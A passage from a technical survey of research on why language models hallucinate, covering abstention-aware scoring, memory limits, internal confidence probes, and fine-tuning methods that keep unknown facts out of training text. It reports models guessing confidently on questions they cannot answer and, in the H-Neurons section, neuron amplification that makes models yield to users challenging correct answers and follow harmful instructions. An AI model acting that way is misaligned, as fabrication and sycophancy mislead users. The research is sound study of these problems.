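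Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that the main benchmarks should use such penalties and state them in the prompt. A single model can then answer or abstain appropriately at every threshold, instead of answering too rarely under one hidden penalty and too often under another.

Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in SimpleQA questions on four frontier models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They compared each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of questions to 14%, based on the published scores, but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.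 When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

The comparison at a penalty of zero is less convincing than the others. There, the safeguard picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so its small gains in accuracy came from a different procedure.

Stating the rule also changed the models' ordinary answers. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

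The experiment supports the claim that scoring models on accuracy discourages a useful safeguard. It does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks, because it involved only prompting finished models, not training them under different rules. Researchers can also design RL rewards around abstention, as Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) do in *Abstain-R1*.

### What declining costs when memory is limited

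*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that better incentives can remove hallucinations. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has to continue text without any contact with the world, and that no reward can change this. But these limits don't make hallucination inevitable, because a transformer that has learned to reply "I don't know" to everything has the same limits and does not hallucinate.

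A more serious objection is that declining the right questions may take a lot of memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) assumes perfect training data and a closed world, where the model only has to classify whether a claim is one of the facts it trained on. These assumptions rule out the missing facts that Kalai and Vempala's result depends on, but a model with too little memory still makes confident errors.

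A guest list shows why. A doorman without room for full names could store a short code for each guest and admit anyone whose name produces a code on the list. He would admit every guest, but also some strangers whose names share a code with a guest's, and he couldn't tell them apart from his records. Data structures called Bloom filters work in a similar way.

Guo and Li prove how a model uses memory most efficiently when log loss, the same kind of penalty as in pre-training, measures its errors. The model gives every fact the same high confidence and most falsehoods zero confidence, but it gives a fraction $q$ of falsehoods exactly the same confidence as the facts. This requires $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact.

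With 10 bits per fact, $q$ is 1/1,024. There are 364 million false claims about the birthdays of a million people, so the model would rate about 355,000 wrong dates as highly as the million right ones. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because any threshold that excluded those wrong dates would exclude every right one too.

A model can make fewer errors with the same memory if it gives up some facts. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with 10 bits per fact that rejects half of the true facts could accept only about one in four million falsehoods. Accepting no falsehoods would take unlimited memory, unless the model rejected everything. The theory is therefore consistent with Kalai and colleagues' point that a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but it implies that the model will also give fewer correct answers.

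The experiments fit the theory well. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the models scored some non-facts as high as the facts. The score distributions required only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a small pre-trained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). All twelve runs were 14–22% above the minimum. In the small transformers, giving more weight to recognising facts made the model accept more falsehoods, so Guo and Li advise putting weight on rejecting false claims during training.

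These models judged strings they were given, which is simpler than writing an answer. A large model also has billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that few may be available for obscure facts, because language and reasoning need them too. Their account can explain invented references better than the once-seen theorem does, since a model may not store a title precisely even if it is repeated in the training data. It also suggests why retrieval helps, since the documents supply information that the weights don't store.

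### Whether the model carries a usable signal

A rule to abstain below 75% confidence only helps if the model can tell 70% from 80%. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues were cautiously optimistic about this ability in their 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In one of their methods, P(True), they show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability of the token "True".

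Later training can damage such signals. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but matched less well after RL. The negative scores of the four newer models at high penalties are consistent with this, although a model with a good signal could also score badly if it doesn't act on it.

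A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, may hold more information than its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the right one higher. If the right spouse outranks three of four wrong ones, the score for that question is 0.75.

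A probe, here a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, ranked answers better than P(True) or the model's own probabilities did. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. These facts count as unknown under the repeated-sampling test, but training the model to decline them would suppress something it has in some sense stored.

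*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for larger models. Of 13 models tested on facts from Wikipedia, the strongest had stored over 95% of the facts, and they failed mostly on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual direction. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also attributes some wrong answers to a failure to retrieve stored facts, and reports that RL can make such facts retrievable again if the model occasionally produces them.

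Hidden knowledge can't yet be used to decide when a model should abstain. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers, and their measure compares candidate answers to the same question. A probe can rank the right spouse above the wrong ones without showing whether the best candidate is 30% or 90% likely to be right. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's default answer. That gain is useful, but generating so many samples takes a lot of computation for everyday use.

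Other researchers look for a more direct warning in individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers to trivia questions to find the neurons that best predicted a wrong answer, and fewer than one in a thousand were enough. For Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 83.6% of the time on trivia, compared with 65.2% using the same number of random neurons, and 95.9% of the time on questions about things that do not exist. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, it was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about nonexistent things, worse than with random neurons (50.6%).

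It is less clear what these neurons represent. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally accepted more false premises, gave in more often to users who challenged a correct answer, and followed more harmful instructions. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to comply with the user. If so, the neurons may show that a model is about to answer regardless of what it knows, not that it lacks the fact.

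*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in a re-test that a few neurons can predict errors, but found that accuracy varied between question sets. The measure was the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, so random guessing would score 50%. For Gemma 3 4B, the result was 97% on biomedical questions, 81% on trivia and only 63% on NQ-Open, a set of ordinary web questions. Even these figures may overstate how well the method works, because the re-test excluded questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts but not on others, where a confidence signal matters most. It also counted refusals as incorrect, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise "I don't know".

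The choice of neurons also seems somewhat arbitrary. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected for Gemma 3 4B, 19 had close stand-ins elsewhere in the network, and no neuron was selected on all three datasets. Switching these neurons off does not replace methods such as CASAL, which train on internal signals of knowledge. When Cavus and colleagues switched them off for trivia questions, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%.

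## Controlled experiments that teach models unfamiliar facts

If Schulman's conjecture is right, training a model on more facts it doesn't know should make it give more false answers, even when the number of examples and the rest of the training stay the same. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

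### Sorting facts by what the model can already produce

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", built from entries in the Wikidata database. The researchers first used their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), to find out which answers the model knew. They put each question to the base model in ten prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted each fact by how many of its 170 answers were right.

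| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any number right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any number right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | Some right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
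| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. The researchers read 100 answers that failed this test and found that 90 were wrong, while the other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. A few "unknown" facts are therefore probably known in another wording. The label still predicts failure well, since the fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

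### Unknown facts do their damage late

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions, varied the share of facts unknown to the model, and fine-tuned it for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the best epoch and 38.8% at the end of training.

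A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the missing known examples might explain a lower score. To check this, the researchers deleted the unknown examples and trained on what remained. This made almost no difference at the best epoch. But after 50 epochs, when the model had learned the unknown examples, the full sets did worse than the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

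A regression on results from every epoch puts numbers on this:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the set is unknown, learning all the unknown examples lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the measured fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). But the data are repeated measurements of the same training runs, and other things change during training, so the comparison with the filtered sets is better evidence of cause.

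The damage also extended to seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0). For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can make it worse at naming who founded an organisation.

Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early or by filtering unknown facts out of the training data. Early stopping is simpler, but Gekhman and colleagues caution that it may work less well when the data mix many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

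Models also learn new facts slowly outside fine-tuning. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on entries from a Google database, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. Each fact appeared once per epoch, and the models needed at least 20 epochs to get close to their lowest error rate. Even the largest model, after the longest training on the smallest dataset, was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had trained on. Always choosing the most probable token cut this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as who wrote a paper. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time, and very long training made this worse.

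The need for repetition probably carries over to chatbots, but the error rates don't, because these models had at most 1.6 billion parameters and weren't trained on ordinary prose. Pre-training text repeats many facts in different wordings, while a fine-tuning set may state a fact only once. Fine-tuning can teach a new fact, as some readers of Goldberg's essay suggested, but it takes many passes, and by then the model has started to lose accuracy elsewhere.

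### Why "maybe known" facts worked best

If unknown facts are harmful, the safest training set might contain only facts the model knows perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time, again with 6,142 examples. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Training facts | All questions, best epoch | Maybe-known questions, best epoch | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
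|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall result. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on maybe-known questions by almost ten points and barely lowered accuracy on highly known ones. A likely reason is that it gives the model practice at producing answers it gets right only some of the time. The natural mixture did just as well at the best epoch, although more than half of its facts were weakly known or unknown, so careful selection matters mainly when training runs long.

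After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model missed 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Gekhman and colleagues count such errors as hallucinations and use the drop in test accuracy as a proxy for them. This is reasonable because the training data contains no abstentions, so the model answers every question and gives a false answer whenever it loses a correct one. But the proxy leaves out most false answers. Even the best model in the table got 56% of the test questions wrong, and more than half of those errors were on unknown facts, where it had little chance of being right.

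### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what models do with questions they can't answer. They start from the idea that a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training example, but can still reduce its loss by finding one response that does fairly well on all of them. They call this a "blind guess":

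$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer (or, in RL, the reward function) for example $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $P$ is a single distribution over responses that does not depend on the question. For obscure violinists, the blind guess is the distribution of birth years among the unfamiliar people in the training set. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will default to the same guess when it is later asked unfamiliar questions.

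They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. The models trained on each set both favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread and the second's towards B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

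One experiment on TriviaQA varied which training questions had "I don't know" as their answer. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, abstained more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned regardless of how familiar the questions were, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. A developer therefore can't teach appropriate abstention just by adding "I don't know" answers to the data.

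Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-unknown training set. The model then answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. AA-Omniscience's net score would rise from −14 to about 14, entirely because the model declined questions.

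### When the reward favours a guess

In RL, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that differed only in the reward for abstaining, which was 0 in one and −3 in the other. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one.

A correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores −3, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$. In the first scheme, abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if $p$ is above 0.6. In the second, abstaining scores −3, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A random choice among four options has an expected reward of −1.75, which is worse than abstaining in the first scheme but better in the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first scheme abstained more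 and the model trained with the second guessed more, as expected from these rewards. The second scheme scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, as accuracy benchmarks do.

Long answers are harder to score, so developers often train a reward model to score them, but that model can hallucinate too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, and when they were all incorrect, it gave low scores. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because rewarding invented facts trains the language model to invent more.

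A "conservative" reward model gives low scores when it can't tell whether an answer is true. To build one, the researchers sampled answers from Llama 2 7B and scored them with FActScore, giving +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. They then trained the same Llama model on these scores to produce the reward model. Llama's answers on unfamiliar topics are mostly false, so the reward model learns to associate such topics with low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which include true claims that Llama can't recognise as true.

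The share of true facts in biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after RL with the standard reward model and 64% after RL with the conservative one. For plots of books and films, it was 45%, 54% and 80%. RL with the conservative reward model produced about as many true facts as RL with the standard one, or more, so the improvement didn't come merely from writing less. When asked about the obscure puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy, while the conservative RL model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

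The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the low scores. Llama's own samples are also more similar than GPT-3.5's to the text the reward model judges during RL, which could itself make the reward model's scores more accurate.

### Losing facts the model already had

Blind guessing explains false answers to unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would start to fail on questions it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes those failures to forgetting, and defines hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning.

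The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall.

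They found two ways to limit the loss. One is to update only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The other is self-distillation, an older technique that penalises the model for departing from its own earlier predictions.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts answered |
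|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Attention-only training protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones, so it suits developers who want to teach a format or a style. Kaplan and colleagues state in an appendix that updating all the attention layers gives too little protection, but their published figures show that it works about as well as updating only one part of those layers.

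Training only on highly known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from roughly 15% to 4–5%, while training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. This fits the earlier result that highly known facts alone are not the best training set.

### How self-distillation works

Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy as the "teacher". Training then continues on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

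$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_j(v)\,\log\frac{p_j(v)}{q_j(v)}$$

At each of the $n$ token positions, $p_j(v)$ is the probability that the teacher assigns to token $v$, and $q_j(v)$ is the probability that the "student", the model being trained, assigns to it. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply both distributions concentrate on their most likely tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

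Suppose a training question is "Which country is Turin in?" The teacher gives "Italy" a probability of 0.95, "Greece" 0.01 and everything else 0.04. If learning new facts has changed the student's probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.37 (at a temperature of 1), and training pushes the student back towards "Italy".

For a new fact, the SFT term favours the new answer, while the distillation term favours the teacher's old distribution over answers. When $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the total loss at the answer token is lowest when the student averages the two, putting half its probability on the new answer and distributing the other half as the teacher would. The new answer is still the most likely one, so the student can learn the fact without becoming fully certain of it.

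The held-out accuracy of 90.8% is about two points below the peak. In two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture scored 11–12 points lower than training on known facts only, and self-distillation reduced the gap to two or three points. Methods that restrict changes to the weights themselves, including LoRA (which trains small add-on matrices), did much worse in the main experiment, reaching 83.4% at best.

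On ordinary training data, the results still favour self-distillation, but it prevented much less harm than in the experiment where half the examples were unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points under ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. But ordinary SFT had first raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.9%, so it ended only 2.6 points below where it began, a difference of six questions on a 229-question test. Self-distillation finished about three points above its starting level and did no worse on a test of general helpfulness.

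### Names and wording that resemble old ones

Kaplan and colleagues also tested why learning new facts displaces old ones. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question format and drew from the same pool of countries, and the model learned both completely.

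After fine-tuning on a million new facts, the model lost 39 points on real places if the new facts used plausible names, but only about 4 if they used random identifiers. Limited capacity would not explain this difference, since it should have made both sets displace old facts. The researchers then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each plausible name with random tokens. With 10,000 facts, the model lost 10.3 points with plausible names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 with random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the four sets ranked in the same order by similarity to those of real cities, with plausible names the most similar.

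They explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a "key", which is its internal representation, and training on a new fact also changes the scores of answers for other subjects with similar keys:

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_h\rangle$$

The left side is the change in the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$. On the right, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions for answer $y$ and for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the keys for the old and new subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so learning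 a fact about the identifier affects Milan less.

This explains the order of the four sets but not the size of the losses. In the theory, forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The average similarity to real cities in the model's last layer was 0.45 for random identifiers and 0.71 for plausible names. By those figures, a million random identifiers should cause far more forgetting than 10,000 plausible names, but the loss was about 4 points for the identifiers and 10.3 for the names. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is qualitative.

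Question wording also affects where training on unfamiliar facts does damage. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They trained a model on biographies of 2,000 of them, so they knew which facts it had seen, and then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When training on unknown people hurt performance on a reasoning task, the damage spread mostly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by about 17% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, and by about 7% on questions with the same meaning in different words.

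Dang and colleagues link the damage to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. After training on unknown facts, the model's attention to the person's name fell, so its answers depended more on the rest of the question. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. But on the EntityQuestions test, this penalty improved accuracy even though attention to names fell further, so the loss of attention can't fully explain the damage.

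They also found that it helps to train the model on unknown facts first and finish with a small share of known ones, a method they call KnownPatch. With 20% known facts, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples gave worse results.

One of their results seems to conflict with the case for early stopping. When every training question about birth years concerned unknown people, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2% after three epochs. Across the four attributes, the relative loss was about as large after one epoch as after three. But these models also had no known examples of the affected question type in their training data, so the comparison can't separate the harm from training on unknown facts from the harm from lacking known ones.

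### Guessing and forgetting together

Kaplan and colleagues consider learned guessing as another explanation for the lost accuracy. Training on either plausible names or random identifiers rewards the model for answering questions outside its knowledge, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases. The damage differed, which is good evidence that guessing did not cause most of the loss on known facts, although a model might learn to guess only when it sees an identifier.

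The test covered only places that the base model knew, so the result is not evidence against the models having learned to guess. A model could keep nearly all of those facts and still name a country at random for every town it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues' experiments tested questions about unfamiliar facts, and the model's response clearly followed the labels on its unfamiliar training examples.

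The two explanations are therefore compatible. Guessing causes errors on questions the model can't answer, and forgetting increases the number of those questions. Suppose a user asks 100 questions and the model can answer 50 of them correctly. If it answers all 100, it will get nearly all of the other 50 wrong, and a 15-point drop in accuracy on known facts will add seven or eight errors. Self-distillation could prevent most of the added errors, but it doesn't train the model to decline the 50 questions it couldn't answer to begin with. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" addresses both problems, since those examples reward abstention and contain no new facts to interfere with old ones. Because relabelling addresses both, its success in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which mechanism was at work.

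"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. Dang and colleagues found that KnownPatch restored much of the lost accuracy even for types of fact missing from the known examples at the end of training. Since those facts had not reappeared in training, the weights must have kept many of them in some form, even though the model had lost the ability to produce them. Kaplan and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the losses they measured.

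Models can lose some known facts even when the training data contains no unknown ones. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two models only on maybe-known facts and then reclassified all the facts. About 21% of the highly known facts had dropped to a lower category in Qwen2-7B and 14% in LLaMA3-8B. Some of this change is noise, because SliCK uses random prompts, but a repeat test of the untrained model indicated that training had caused much of it. The second stage of their method therefore mixes some highly known facts back into the training data.

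## Trials that change the text a model is trained to imitate

The controlled experiments mostly used training answers that contained a single fact. Ordinary training answers are longer, and a paragraph about a town may contain twelve facts the model has already learned and three it hasn't. Several methods edit such answers before training, without changing the loss. In August 2026, Becker and colleagues compared four of them as forms of knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, which restricts the target answers to claims the base model has already learned. Every run in the main comparison started from the same base model, Qwen 3 4B, and the same 3,468 questions from Open Assistant, a collection of crowd-sourced conversations.

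### Relabelling or dropping whole examples

Earlier methods judged each example as a whole. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the reference answers. They kept the reference answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know. Later work, such as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), often describes R-Tuning as replacing unknown answers with "I don't know", but that is only a variant in the original paper.

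Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is 100% if the model assigns more confidence to every right answer than to any wrong one. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the gain exceeded three points only for the largest model, LLaMA-13B. Models trained with R-Tuning also declined 87–99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those figures don't show how many answerable questions the models would decline. Liu and colleagues, who developed a rival method called Prereq-Tune, measured this for R-Tuning's "I don't know" variant on Llama 3 8B. The model declined 85.3% of the questions it couldn't answer, but also 35.5% of the questions it could.

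Another version of R-Tuning decides which examples to mark as unsure without using reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question from the model and marks the half of the questions whose answers vary most. This version had higher average precision than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. But because it always marks half the questions, a model that could answer 90 of 100 correctly would be trained to express doubt about at least 40 of those 90.

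Developers can also drop training examples that are unfamiliar to the model. NOVA, the method in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025), separately estimates how familiar the model is with the question and with the target answer, then uses a reward model to help select good examples from the familiar ones. If an answer contains one unfamiliar date among a dozen familiar facts, dropping the whole example discards those facts too.

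### Training on the model's own answers

Another way to keep unknown facts out of the training text is to have the base model write the answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) arrived at this idea in *FLAME* through a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B. The model's biographies had a FActScore of 55.4 when it could read retrieved documents and 39.1 when it couldn't. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the biographies written with documents and tested it without them. It scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 after fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory, so the more accurate training text produced a slightly less accurate model.

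FLAME's supervised step extends this to mixed instructions. A model first picks out the questions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. The base model then writes ten answers to each of these, after seeing five similar questions with human answers. Other requests, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers. (FLAME also has a preference-training step that builds on this one.)

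With Llama 2 70B, this raised FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. Errors fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9, so the gain did not come simply from writing less. A judge model rated the answers to general instructions about as helpful as before.

FLAME's supervised step has not worked on smaller models. Becker and colleagues measured a FActScore of 33.4 with FLAME and 34.1 with human answers, and Liu and colleagues measured 30.3 with FLAME and 32.7 with human answers on Llama 3 8B. This is probably because small models make more mistakes in the answers they write, and FLAME trains on those answers without checking them.

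Evidence Rewrite, one of Becker and colleagues' two new methods, adds a fact-checking step. The base model drafts an answer and then expands it to about twice the length. GPT-4o mini splits the longer draft into claims, compares each with Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones. The expansion makes up for the claims that fact-checking removes.

### Cutting the claims a model finds unlikely

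UNIT keeps the human answer and removes the claims that the base model is least sure of. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measure this with claim-conditioned probability. At each token of a claim, they take the base model's most likely alternatives, and a second model sorts these by whether they would preserve the claim's meaning, contradict it or make a different kind of claim. The token's score is:

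$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training data, and a language model rewrote each answer from the remaining claims. They calculated a claim's uncertainty from the probabilities the base model gave its tokens. Suppose an answer states that a violinist "was born in 1987", and after "born in" the base model gives "1987" a probability of 0.2, other years 0.6 and cities 0.2. Cities are excluded because a birthplace is a different kind of claim, so "1987" scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of all its tokens' scores, or 0.75 here if every other token scores 1.

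They tested this on 16 combinations of model and training data, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and evaluated each on two sets of questions. The share of true claims rose in all 32 comparisons, by 3 to 21 points on biographies. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore accuracy, rated Llama's answers less informative in every comparison but Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16. Training lasted only three epochs, so unfamiliar claims in long answers can do harm even in short runs. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues had found that stopping early avoided most of the harm from unfamiliar short answers.

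In one variant, Wu and colleagues leave the answer unchanged and append a list of the claims the model is unsure about. The answer keeps its detail, and users can see which claims to check.

### Recall Rewrite on one answer

The other new method, Recall Rewrite, tests what the model knows by asking it questions. Suppose the training data pairs a request to describe Maren Oldvik, an invented violinist, with this answer: "Maren Oldvik is a Norwegian violinist. She was born in 1987, studied in Vienna and has recorded Grieg's violin sonatas. Her recordings are a lovely place to start."

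GPT-5 mini first splits the answer into claims. It also lists unstated knowledge that the answer depends on, such as the form of a haiku if the user requests one. The remark that her recordings are lovely is an opinion, so it stays without a test. That leaves four claims about Oldvik to test.

GPT-5 mini then writes five questions for each claim that are meant not to give away the answer, such as "In which year was the violinist Maren Oldvik born?" The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness. GPT-5 mini marks each of the ten answers as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

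For question $j$, let $e_j$ be the number of answers that state the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The base model counts as knowing the claim if:

$$\left|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\right| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\right| \le 2$$

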